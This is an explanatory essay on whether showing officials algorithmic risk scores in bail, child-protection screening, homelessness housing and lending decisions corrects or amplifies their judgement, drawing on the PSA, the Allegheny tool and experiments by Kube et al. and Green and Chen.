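# Does showing a risk score alongside the case file amplify or correct human judgement in high-stakes decisions?

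## What does a risk score add to a case file, and what would count as correcting or amplifying a judgement?

A risk score is a model's estimate, shown as a number or a category, of how likely a person is to have a specific bad outcome, such as missing a court date or coming to serious harm at home. Courts, child protection agencies, homelessness services and clinics use these models as decision aids. They show the score next to the information their officials already have and leave the decision to the official.

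The case for showing officials a risk score rests on human error. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, point to research in which judges mispredicted who would reoffend, and to a simulation in which an algorithm that decided on pretrial detention cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. But the simulated algorithm replaced the judge, whereas in practice judges see the score and still make the decision. An official who sees a score may make fewer mistakes, and may also use the better information to pursue his or her existing aims more effectively. To tell these effects apart, one needs to know what goes into a score and what a decision involves besides prediction.

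### From past records to a number on a screen

Judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, when they decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers analysed 1.5 million past cases from about 300 jurisdictions and picked the nine factors that best predicted trouble after release. One is age at arrest. The others concern the charge and the criminal record, including any pending charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates and a past sentence to incarceration.

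Each factor adds points according to how strongly it was associated with the outcome in the old records. APPR, which publishes the tool's documentation, lists four factors for missing court and seven for a new arrest in its guide *How the PSA Works*. The points for each outcome add up to a total, which is converted to a score from 1 to 6. A separate total for violent offences becomes a yes-or-no flag. Most readers would call little of this artificial intelligence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools in court, reports that the weights seem to come from logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers.

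Judges see different information in different places. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied the PSA in Utah counties where judges made the first bail decision from files alone, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file held the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and judges could also search criminal histories online. The PSA printout added the scores, the values of the nine inputs, the past events behind those values, and a recommendation on release. A sample display from Fresno County, California, also translates scores into success rates, giving 89% for a score of 1 on court appearance and 85% for a score of 2 on new arrests.

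Most of the nine inputs are facts that a diligent judge could find without the tool. The printout gathers them, weights them the same way every time, and attaches a suggestion. A trial that compares judges with and without the printout tests all of these together, so it is hard to attribute any effect to the score alone.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect must either screen a report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. To build its second version, described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) took records of children whose cases the county had investigated between 2010 and 2014. For each child, they added 451 variables from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural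 health and birth records. A statistical procedure kept 126 of these and weighted them to predict whether a court would place the child outside the home within two years. The researchers then converted the predicted probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, each covering five per cent of the children referred.

No screener could read all that during a call. Before the tool, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues, screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation itself. The score therefore brings in history that would otherwise go largely unread. Under the version 2 rules, the screen shows the score on a green-to-red bar for only 72% of reports. If the highest score on the report is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, a "High-Risk Protocol" message replaces the bar, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides this in writing. For a smaller group of reports with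 low scores and only older children, a recommendation to screen out appears. The investigators who take over afterwards never see the score, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

Both tools are informative but far from exact. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Allegheny model reaches about 0.76. For pretrial tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review with values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A score of 20 in Allegheny puts a child in the top 5% of those referred, but the screener still has to work out what probability that rank implies.

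The model predicts placement by a court as a proxy for harm, which the county cannot observe directly. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept the worry that such a model may predict how the system responds to families instead of how much danger children are in. To check this, they matched scores to hospital records. The odds of a hospital encounter for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for high-risk referrals as for the rest. This is somewhat reassuring, but the association is fairly modest for a tool used for this purpose.

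### Why a prediction is not yet a decision

Between 2016 and 2018, the first version of the Allegheny tool also marked some reports for investigation by default. Staff followed 61% of those defaults, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Some of their decisions to override the other 39% may have been mistakes. But a person can fully accept a prediction and still decide not to act on it, and a simple model shows why.

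Suppose that intervening costs C, whatever happens afterwards. Holding back costs nothing if all goes well and L if the bad outcome follows. An official who believes the risk to be p expects to lose pL by holding back, so intervening is the cheaper course whenever pL is greater than C. In other words, the official intervenes when

p > t, where t = C/L.

The official's threshold, t, reflects a value judgement, since "cost" here covers a defendant's lost job or a family's distress as well as public money. An official with t = 0.5 regards the bad outcome as twice as costly as the intervention, and so treats a needless intervention and a missed case as equally bad errors. With t = 0.3, a missed case is about 2.3 times as bad as a needless intervention. Data can't settle which threshold is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise say that choosing the cut-off between "low" and "high" risk is a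 normative matter. A recommendation differs from a prediction because it depends on such a choice. Albright, writing on algorithms in criminal justice, describes recommendations as the product of a normative mapping. With the PSA, each locality draws up its own table that turns scores into release conditions, so the table already reflects someone's choice of threshold, which may differ from the judge's.

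The threshold model assumes that intervening always prevents the loss. Imai and colleagues object that a risk score estimates only what happens if nobody intervenes. They sort defendants into four types: those who would not be rearrested with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without it, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Two people with the same score can belong to different types, and cash bail makes sense as prevention only for the third. If an intervention averts only half the loss, the threshold in the model doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 for the more cautious official. So an official who appears to ignore a high score may doubt that the intervention works.

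A score can alter the decision through p, through t, or through both. Designers expect it to work through p, with the official revising a belief after seeing the number. The effect through t is less obvious. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. A low score may serve as a second opinion that shields the judge from blame. Suppose a judge puts C at 3 and L at 10, with 4 of those 10 coming from the prospect of public blame. If a low score removes the blame, L falls to 6 and the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the judge becomes more lenient without having learned anything about the defendant.

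The two routes are hard to distinguish from a single release, which could reflect a low estimate of risk (p) or a high threshold for detention (t). Economists can partly distinguish them by examining many decisions together. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) tested whether judges' pretrial release decisions in New York City were consistent with accurate predictions combined with some set of preferences and some private information. If no such combination fits, the judge must be mispredicting. Experiments can separate the two more directly by asking people for their risk estimate as well as their decision.

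### One accurate score, two officials

Suppose one official intervenes when they estimate the risk to be above 0.3, and a less cautious official does so when they estimate it to be above 0.5. Their estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.15. In a case whose true risk is 0.4, the more cautious official intervenes about 75% of the time and the other about 25%. If both see an exact score of 0.4 and believe it, the more cautious official always intervenes and the other never does.

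| True risk | Unaided, t = 0.3 | Unaided, t = 0.5 | Gap | With exact score, t = 0.3 | With exact score, t = 0.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | under 1% | 9 points | 0% | 0% | none |
| 0.4 | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 0.7 | over 99% | 91% | 9 points | 100% | 100% | none |

The score removed the officials' errors in estimating risk, while their values stayed the same in both halves of the table. When the risk was between their thresholds, those errors made their decisions more alike than their values warranted, because the cautious official sometimes underestimated the risk and let the person go, and the other sometimes overestimated it and stepped in. When the risk is above or below both thresholds, their values lead to the same decision, and the score removes the occasional errors that made them differ.

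An accurate score can therefore make officials' decisions more or less alike overall, depending on how risk is distributed across the caseload. If risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the two officials erred independently, they would reach different decisions in about 24% of cases unaided and 20% with the exact score. If most cases had risks between 0.3 and 0.5, the score would increase disagreement. An imperfect score could also have this effect. If it halved each official's error, the rates for the middle case would move from 75% and 25% to about 91% and 9%.

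A score affects shared mistakes differently. Suppose both officials overestimate the risk in a certain kind of case by 0.2 on average, so that a true risk of 0.2 looks like 0.4 to them. Without the score, one intervenes 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the exact score, neither intervenes, because 0.2 is below both thresholds. Advocates of risk scores usually have this situation in mind, and here the score corrects the mistake as they hope.

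### What "correct" and "amplify" mean

A score corrects judgement when it moves decisions closer to those that would best serve the institutional goal, given the best available evidence. The institutional goal is what the organisation has chosen to achieve through its decisions, which may differ from what each official would prefer. A score amplifies judgement when it gives an official's existing values, biases or habits more influence over the decision. In the table, changing the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 shifts the intervention rate in the middle case by 50 points without the score and by 100 points with it, so the score doubles the influence of the official's values on that case. For the person at 0.7, the score removes that influence.

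A score can correct and amplify a judgement at the same time. Suppose the agency's threshold is 0.3, so it wants an intervention for a person at 0.4. The score raises the cautious official's chance of intervening from 75% to 100%, which is a correction, and lowers the other official's from 25% to 0%, which moves that official further from the agency's policy. It has amplified both officials' values, but only the cautious official's matched the agency's. When services are scarce, the disagreement can be about more than caution. A homelessness service may want to house the person who would fare worst without help, while a caseworker prefers the one likely to do best with it. This conflict is the subject of one experiment on homelessness services.

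Whether the score improved decisions therefore depends on the standard used, and there are at least three. Accuracy of belief is how close the official's estimate comes to the true risk. Fit with the institutional goal is whether the decision is the one the organisation wants. Consistency is whether different officials would treat the same person alike. In the middle case, with the agency's threshold at 0.3, the score turns noisy beliefs into perfectly accurate ones. Fit, averaged over the two officials, stays at 50%. Consistency falls to zero, because the officials, acting independently, agreed 38% of the time before the score and never agree after it.

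Consistency also applies to a single official's decisions. Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, complains that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day. A score can make each judge more consistent from day to day while widening the differences between judges. With the exact score, the cautious official always treats two identical people at 0.4 alike, compared with about 62% of the time unaided. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) lists accuracy and consistency between screeners as separate outcomes, along with workload and disparities.

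### The outcomes nobody sees

The worked example uses the true risk, which no real study has. To know whether a judge was right to detain someone, a researcher would need to know what that person would have done if released, and nobody observes that. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes, or labels, enter the data. Child protection has a similar problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that foster placement after an investigation is observed only for children whose reports someone screened in.

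The Allegheny data held 82,211 records, each for one child on one referral, but the model's builders could use only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. A model trained this way estimates the risk among people whom earlier officials selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this as the difference between P(Y=1|X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded facts, and P(Y|X, D=1), the same probability given also that a human chose to proceed. The first is wanted, but the model estimates the second. The two are equal only if the selected people resemble the others with the same recorded facts, and there is usually reason to doubt that they do, since a judge, for example, may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that the database doesn't record.

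Missing outcomes also make it hard to compare the tool with the official, especially when the tool is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a lender's data. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but no such records existed when the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved. Likewise, in bail decisions, a tool that is harsher than the judge is far easier to check than one that is more lenient.

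Randomising whether the judge sees the score solves a good part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received the PSA for a random selection of first hearings. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 arrested people in each group, the judge releases 600 without the score, of whom 60 are rearrested and 540 are not. With the score, the judge releases 650, of whom 70 are rearrested and 580 are not. Let N be the number in each group who would not be rearrested if released. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from sampling error. The number of people restricted needlessly is N − 540 without the score and N − 580 with it. Subtracting one from the other cancels N and shows that the score spared 40 people a needless restriction but led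 to 10 more rearrests.

The judge released a net 50 more people and saw 10 more rearrests, a rate of 20%. This is an improvement if the institution's threshold is above 20%, and a worsening if it is lower. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the changes in releases and rearrests, but someone still has to decide how many needless restrictions are worth imposing to prevent one rearrest.

The method works only if defendants don't know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change their behaviour, and if decisions in one case don't depend on the scores shown in others. The second condition is more doubtful. A judge who has read several hundred printouts may learn what drives the score and apply that knowledge to cases without a printout, which would make the score look less influential than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues restricted their analysis to first arrests to make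 this condition more credible. The subtraction also gives only the difference between judging with and without the score, not the error rate of either. For a tool deciding alone, it gives only upper and lower bounds on how the tool would compare. In Utah, Imai and colleagues went further by collecting everything the judge had seen, including the officers' statements, so that they could compare defendants whose files looked alike to the judge. That is rarely possible where officials meet the person face to face.

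Consistency is harder to study in the field, because usually only one judge makes a given decision about a real defendant. In experiments with vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a case, researchers can show the same case to hundreds of participants and count how often they disagree, but the participants know that their decisions won't detain anyone.

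## What happens when people with different priorities see the same predictions?

*Just Resource Allocation?* (Kube, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports a vignette experiment on homelessness services. Members of the public chose which of two homeless households should get a scarce place in supported housing, and some also saw a model's predictions about both households. The team concluded that the predictions reinforced whatever priority a person already had. People who favoured the neediest household chose it more often, and people who favoured the household likely to do best chose that one more often. The data support much of this, but leave unclear how far the predictions strengthened people's priorities and how far they created them.

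### Two ways to award a scarce place

When a good isn't for sale, the institution that controls it has to decide who gets it. The political theorist Jon Elster called the rules institutions use for this "local justice", and they vary considerably between settings. Armies have drafted soldiers by lottery, liver transplant programmes put the sickest patients first, and medical triage often favours those who will benefit most.

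Homelessness services face a similar choice between rules. Emergency shelter gives a household a short stay. Transitional housing gives it a stable home for longer, with a caseworker and sometimes treatment, but it costs much more and has too few places. Kube and colleagues judged both need and success by whether a household would need homeless services again within two years. A vulnerability-oriented person gives a transitional housing place to the household most likely to return if it gets only shelter, while an outcome-oriented person gives it to the household least likely to return if it gets transitional housing.

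Suppose a caseworker has one place and two households, X and Y.

| Household | Risk of returning after emergency shelter | Risk of returning after transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| X | High | High |
| Y | Medium | Low |

A vulnerability-oriented person would choose X, the household that would do worse in a shelter, while an outcome-oriented person would choose Y, which would do better in transitional housing. If "high" means a 70% chance of returning, "medium" 50% and "low" 30%, then housing X leads to an expected 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 returns, and housing Y leads to 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. On these figures, housing X prevents no returns, because X's risk is 70% in either setting. A vulnerability-oriented person may still think that the household in the most trouble has the first claim on a stable home, whatever happens two years later.

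Household Y would also gain more from the place, since its risk would fall by a category while X's would stay the same. Choosing the household with the largest gain is a third rule, and it sometimes conflicts with the outcome-oriented one. A household whose risk would fall from high to medium gains more than one whose risk is low in either service, but the low-risk household would still have the lower risk afterwards. Kube and colleagues knew of this rule but left it aside because it was hard to separate cleanly from the others with only three risk categories. An outcome-oriented participant in their data may therefore have been looking for the household that would end up safest or the one that would gain most.

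### The records, the model and the three tasks

The households came from the records of the homelessness system in St. Louis, Missouri, for 2007 to 2014. The records and calls to the city's homeless hotline gave 35 facts about each of 13,940 households when they first entered the system. The team estimated each household's risk of returning after each service with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees, a model that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. For the service a household did not receive, the prediction is based on households that did receive it. The model reached an AUC of 0.75, about the same as the Allegheny tool. The team then sorted the predicted risks into low, medium and high.

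Kube and colleagues recruited 520 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $3 each. To catch careless answers, the team repeated two questions in each of the two tasks that involved choosing between households. They dropped anyone who answered both repeated questions inconsistently in either task, which left 458 people. Including everyone did not change the results.

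All participants did three tasks in the same order. In the first, they studied the same ten example households, but only a random half saw the model's risk categories. Everyone then sorted ten new households into low, medium or high risk, assuming each would get transitional housing.

The second task was the main experiment. Participants saw ten pairs of households and chose one from each pair for transitional housing, knowing that the other would go to a shelter. The team had picked the pairs so that the two priorities would always lead to different choices. A random half of the participants saw only descriptions, with details such as household size, monthly income and disability. The rest also saw the model's risk category for each household in each service. Each person's outcome-oriented score was the number of times, out of ten, that they picked the outcome-oriented household.

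In the third task, participants chose one household from each of ten more pairs, seeing the predictions but no descriptions. The team told one third of participants to favour the neediest household and another third to make the most efficient assignment. The remaining third received no instruction about whom to favour. The team classified these participants by their choices, and anyone who scored at least seven out of ten for one priority counted as that type.

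The team put this task last so that it could not influence choices in the main experiment, but this meant that the earlier tasks could influence a person's type.

### What the participants did

Of the 179 people who received no goal, 94 were outcome-oriented, 67 were vulnerability-oriented and 18 were neither. So 90% followed one priority fairly consistently. In simulated groups of people choosing at random, between 29% and 52% met the same standard. People clearly follow a rule when they have only predictions to go on, but it is less certain that they had that rule before they started the survey.

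Seeing the model's predictions earlier made people much more likely to be outcome-oriented. Among those with a type, 82 of the 126 people (65%) who had seen predictions in the first or second task were outcome-oriented, compared with 12 of the 35 (34%) who had seen none. Studying the ten marked examples was enough to have this effect, since 28 of the 40 people (70%) who did so and then saw only descriptions in the second task were outcome-oriented.

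Kube and colleagues infer that the public divides into three roughly equal groups. One is vulnerability-oriented with or without predictions, another is outcome-oriented either way, and the third switches from vulnerability-oriented to outcome-oriented after seeing predictions. The experiment supports the direction of this effect better than its size. The unexposed group had only 35 people, and a rough 95% interval for the difference between groups runs from 13 to 49 percentage points. The team also measured each person's orientation only once, so they inferred the switching by comparing groups. If some people switched the other way, more than a third would have switched in total.

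The survey's introduction told everyone, including the unexposed group, that researchers and service providers care about whether a household needs help again, and the first task asked everyone to predict this. The difference between the groups therefore comes from seeing the model's predictions, not merely from thinking about outcomes.

The main experiment produced the result for which the study is best known. The table gives average outcome-oriented scores from the second task.

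| Participants | Descriptions only | Descriptions and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-oriented | 4.10 | 6.83 |
| Vulnerability-oriented | 4.42 | 2.67 |
| Both types together | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The two types made similar choices when they saw only the descriptions, and the small difference between them could easily have been due to chance. When they also saw the predictions, their choices differed by more than four points.

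### Did the predictions amplify a priority?

In this experiment, the two types' choices did not differ at all until they saw predictions. The predictions made their priorities count for more, but the influence of those priorities on choices rose from roughly nothing. "Revealed" is therefore a more natural word for the effect than "amplified", which suggests that an existing difference grew larger.

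That description assumes the priority existed before the predictions appeared, but the order of the tasks makes this hard to confirm. Someone who saw predictions in the second task may have settled on a rule there and used it again a few minutes later on the very similar third task. In the data, this person would look the same as someone whose long-held priority had guided both sets of choices. Someone who saw only descriptions in the second task had no chance to form such a habit, so their choices in the two tasks would match less well.

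The change in types creates a second problem. If predictions make some vulnerability-oriented people outcome-oriented, those who remain vulnerability-oriented are probably the more committed. Their scores would then be lower than those of the vulnerability-oriented people who saw only descriptions, even if the predictions changed nobody's choices.

The results for people who had studied the marked examples help with this second problem, because all of them had seen predictions before the second task. Among those with a type, the outcome-oriented share was similar whether the second task showed predictions (27 of 41) or not (28 of 40), so the two groups probably contained a similar mix of people. Predictions raised outcome-oriented people's scores from 4.11 to 7.19. They lowered vulnerability-oriented people's scores only from 3.92 to 3.07, a difference that could easily be chance with groups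 of only 12 and 14 people.

Most of the fall from 4.42 to 2.67 in the table therefore comes from people who had not studied the marked examples. Among them, 23 of 35 were vulnerability-oriented without predictions, but only 18 of 45 were with predictions. People who stay vulnerability-oriented when shown predictions are likely to be the more committed ones. So the evidence that predictions strengthen an outcome-oriented priority is much firmer than the evidence that they strengthen a vulnerability-oriented one.

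Kube and colleagues assigned the predictions at random, so comparing everyone who saw them with everyone who did not avoids the problem of types. The figures here combine the averages and standard deviations they report for eight subgroups. The 75 people who saw only descriptions had an average score of 4.3 (standard deviation 2.1), and the 86 who also saw predictions had an average of 5.3 (standard deviation 3.3). The one-point increase is probably real, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.9. The evidence for a wider spread is stronger, since the variance was about two and a half times as large.

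These figures leave out the 18 people who fitted neither type, but including them could not have changed the result much. Even if all 18 had seen predictions and scored exactly five, the standard deviation with predictions would still have been about 3.0. The predictions therefore made people's choices vary more, and this conclusion does not depend on how people were sorted into types.

People who saw only descriptions also differed somewhat from each other. If each had had the same 43% chance of picking the outcome-oriented household in every pair, the standard deviation would have been about 1.6, but it was 2.1. They may have disagreed about how much weight to give to children or disability, for example, but their differences had little to do with the priority they showed in the third task.

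If every pair of households was equally divisive, two participants picked at random would disagree about 49% of the time without predictions and 50% of the time with them. Predictions hardly change the amount of disagreement, but they make a household's chances depend less on how a given person happens to read its description and much more on which person makes the decision. Kube and colleagues regard the greater consistency of each person's choices as a gain in procedural fairness, because inconsistent decisions can seem arbitrary to the people they affect. But a household denied housing by an outcome-oriented caseworker could still complain that a caseworker with different priorities would have housed it.

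It is hard to say whether the predictions corrected anyone's judgement, because the goal of American homelessness policy is not entirely clear. Under federal guidance, services should put the households at greatest risk first, but evaluators often judge services by how many households return to homelessness. Judged by the federal guidance, the average participant made the right choice in 5.7 of the ten pairs without predictions and in 4.7 with them, so the predictions made decisions slightly worse. If the goal is to house those who will fare best, the same change is an improvement.

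### Information or framing?

Kube and colleagues consider two explanations for the divergence. In the first, which they call the information channel, people know whom they want to help but can't identify that household from a description alone, and the predictions let them do so. In the threshold model, this changes the official's belief about risk. In the second, the framing channel, seeing predicted outcomes changes what people think the decision is about, which is closer to a change in the official's values.

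In the first task, participants who had studied the examples without the model's categories put an average of 3.69 of ten new households in the right category, compared with about 3.3 expected from guessing. Those who had studied the examples with the categories marked averaged 4.75. So most people who saw only descriptions in the main experiment had almost no idea which household the model rated as more vulnerable. Even someone firmly committed to the neediest household would have chosen almost at random with respect to predicted risk. This alone could explain why the two types looked the same without predictions.

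The team is right that perfect training would have left the predictions with nothing to add, and that the predictions still had a large effect on people who had studied the marked examples. But those people misclassified more than half of the households, so their results mainly show that ten examples are a poor substitute for the predictions. The results don't show how much framing contributed.

The best evidence for framing is that people's types changed after exposure. This change seems to have affected choices only when people also had predictions to act on. Among those who saw only descriptions in the second task, people who had studied the marked examples scored 4.1 on average, and people who had not scored 4.5. If the examples had already made some people outcome-oriented, those people could not yet act on the new priority. Kube and colleagues conclude that information probably explains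 most of the effect on people with fixed priorities and that both channels affect those who switch, but they accept that their design cannot separate the two.

A later test with language models also fits the information channel. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave the same ten pairs to eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, and ran each pair ten times under each condition. With descriptions alone, a model typically favoured the vulnerable household in some pairs and the outcome-oriented household in others. With predictions alone, each model followed one priority very consistently, and seven of the eight were outcome-oriented. With both, all but one moved towards the choices they had made with predictions alone.

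The results from these language models suggest that the pattern doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human ideas of justice, although the models are now old and aren't substitutes for caseworkers. The pattern can arise in any decision-maker that follows a simple rule about risk and can't work out the risk from the description. Pokharel and colleagues found no framing effect when they asked each model to predict outcomes before choosing. This was a weaker test than the one with human participants, because the language models had only their own guesses, while the people saw predictions from a model trained on real outcomes.

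### What happens when someone states the goal

Participants who received instructions in the third task largely followed them. Kube and colleagues report that most of those told to favour the neediest household did so in a high proportion of pairs, and that the group told to pursue efficiency did similarly well. So people can set their own preferences aside when an organisation states its goal and the display shows exactly what that goal requires. However, this was an easy test, because the participants had no descriptions to distract them, no experience of the work and no reason to resist the instruction.

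The examples in the survey's instructions reveal a problem with the definition of "outcome-oriented". The paper defines an outcome-oriented choice by the lowest risk after transitional housing, but the instructions defined efficiency as the largest fall in risk. In the first example, one household's risk would fall from 90% in a shelter to 70% in transitional housing, and another's from 70% to 30%. The neediest-first rule picks the household at 90%, and the efficient rule picks the other, because its risk falls by 40 points instead of 20. In the second example, one household's risk would fall from 30% to 20% and the other's from 90% to 60%. The survey told participants that both rules pick the household at 90%, because its risk falls by 30 points instead of 10. Under the paper's definition, the outcome-oriented choice would be the other household, whose risk would end at 20%.

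The same ambiguity affects Kube and colleagues' estimate of how often the two priorities conflict in practice. All ten pairs in the main experiment involved a conflict, which is far from typical. For the estimate, they repeatedly drew households at random from a dataset of 10,043 and checked whether the two priorities would give a single place to different households.

| How the display shows risk | Choosing one of two households | Choosing one of five households |
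|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Ten categories | 13.4% | 16.4% |
| Exact probabilities | 33.5% | 63.1% |

With three categories, many households look identical, so the priorities seldom lead to different choices. The pattern in the main experiment would therefore matter in very few cases for an agency that shows caseworkers two households at a time and only three categories. It would matter much more with longer lists and finer predictions, because a caseworker who sees exact probabilities for five households would face a conflict between the priorities in most decisions.

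These figures also seem to define the outcome-oriented choice as the household with the largest gain. Suppose it were instead the household with the lowest risk after transitional housing. A household with a higher risk in a shelter will usually also have a higher risk in transitional housing, so the priorities should then conflict in more than half of all pairs when the display shows exact probabilities, rather than in a third of them as in the table.

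Stating a goal may have less effect in a real agency than it had in the survey. St. Louis later adopted questionnaire-based scores to rank households by vulnerability, as federal policy required. Pokharel and colleagues studied which households assessed there from 2021 to 2024 received intensive housing support. The main vulnerability score predicted who received it with an AUC of about 0.69 for single adults, but only 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, barely better than chance. Caseworkers may still have used the scores, since a placement also depends on a suitable home being free at the right moment. But the results show that the most vulnerable households are not guaranteed the places even when policy prioritizes them and a score ranks them.

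### Would caseworkers respond in the same way?

Kube and colleagues note that their participants were not caseworkers. About 87% identified only as white, 39% were women, and none had to explain a decision to a family. The survey also distinguished only two priorities. A real caseworker might favour families with children, people who have waited longest, or people whom a particular programme is well equipped to help, and the survey would have classified each of these preferences as one of the two types or as neither.

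Kube and colleagues said on a July 2022 conference poster, which had the same title as the paper, that the next step was to replicate the study with homelessness caseworkers. Nobody appears to have published such a replication. The closest evidence is about what caseworkers did without predictions.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, examined the services that St. Louis caseworkers assigned between 2007 and 2014, before the city had a formula for setting priorities. A statistical model using only a household's recorded details predicted who got emergency shelter (AUC 0.95) and who got transitional housing (AUC 0.94). Caseworkers were therefore far more consistent than the online participants had been with descriptions alone. Some of this consistency may come from rules about whom each programme accepts, but it leaves much less inconsistency for predictions to remove.

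These caseworkers also seem to have known something about who would benefit. Pokharel and colleagues found a few simple rules that reproduced about three quarters of the assignments, and treated the rest as the caseworkers' own discretion. In 688 cases, the rules would have assigned a shelter but the caseworker chose transitional housing, the better service. These households were less vulnerable than a random selection of those the rules would have sent to a shelter, and by the team's estimates they gained more from transitional housing. So even without seeing predictions, caseworkers who departed from routine tended to favour households that would gain more over those that were more vulnerable. If they could already judge from experience who would gain, they would learn less from the predictions than the online participants did, and any large effect on their choices would have to come mainly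 from framing.

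## Does a score change what people believe about a case, or how much weight they give to risk?

The homelessness experiment left open whether predictions changed what people believed about the households or what they thought the decision was about. To separate the two, Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to judge either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for home improvement loans, with or without a risk score. They concluded that the score made people's beliefs more accurate but also led them to give more weight to risk, which undid some of the benefit. Their data show fairly clearly that decisions did not follow beliefs as advocates of risk scores expect. It is less clear that people's priorities changed, because the experiment never measured the beliefs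 of the people who made the decisions.

### Why decisions alone cannot answer the question

In an earlier experiment that Green and Chen discuss, 83 law students passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The sentences alone can't show whether the assessment made the students care more about risk or only changed how dangerous they thought each defendant was.

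Green and Chen therefore divide a judgement into two steps. In the first, risk prediction, a person estimates the risk from the facts of a case. In the second, decision-making, the person combines that perceived risk with other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or the government's aim of lending to poorer households. In the threshold model, the first step produces p and the second contains t. A score's designers expect it to affect only the first step. If they are right, two cases with the same perceived risk should have the same chance of a harsh decision, whether or not the person deciding saw a score.

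To test this, a researcher has to know how much risk participants perceive. Asking each participant for both a risk estimate and a decision would make everyone think about risk, including people who saw no score. If scores work by drawing attention to risk, this could hide their effect. Green and Chen instead asked some people for predictions and others for decisions.

### The two-by-two design

In both the bail and loan settings, half of the participants saw the score. Separately, a random quarter made predictions and the rest made decisions, which gave four groups per setting. The participants came from Mechanical Turk in May 2020, and the analysis includes only those who passed the comprehension and attention checks.

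Everyone read short profiles drawn from a pool of 300 real cases in their setting. Green and Chen trained the bail model on records of 47,141 felony defendants and the loan model on records of 45,218 home improvement loans. The models were about as accurate as pretrial tools in use, with AUCs of 0.67 for bail and 0.69 for loans. The bail score estimated the chance that a released defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and the loan score estimated the chance of default. Both appeared as a percentage rounded to the nearest ten, with no recommendation. All the defendants in the records had been free before trial, so the researchers knew how each case turned out.

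Predictors estimated the risk for 40 people and could earn a bonus of up to $1 on top of a $3 fee. The bonus depended on a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Under this rule, an honest estimate maximises the expected bonus. Deciders received a flat $3 and chose whether to detain or release 30 defendants, or whether to reject or approve 30 loans. A tutorial had told them which considerations matter, including some unrelated to risk.

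Green and Chen then used the predictors' estimates to stand in for the deciders' beliefs about risk. For each decision, they took the average estimate from predictors who had seen the same defendant's profile under the same condition, either with or without a score. Each average included about 18 predictions.

Their main analysis was a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·r + c·S + d·(r × S).

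Here P is the probability that a participant detains the defendant or rejects the applicant, r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and S is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. The full model also allows some participants to be harsher than others, some cases to receive harsher decisions than their perceived risk would suggest, and participants' decisions to drift as they work through the 30 cases.

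If the score changes only beliefs, c and d should both be zero, because r already includes that change. If c is positive and d is zero, people who see the score are harsher at every level of perceived risk. If d is positive, their decisions respond more strongly to perceived risk.

### What the participants did

The two settings produced quite different results.

| | Bail, no score | Bail, with score | Loans, no score | Loans, with score |
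|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Prediction quality (1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Share detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Modelled share at 30% perceived risk | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Modelled share at 60% perceived risk | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

The modelled shares describe a typical participant, so they don't average out to the overall shares.

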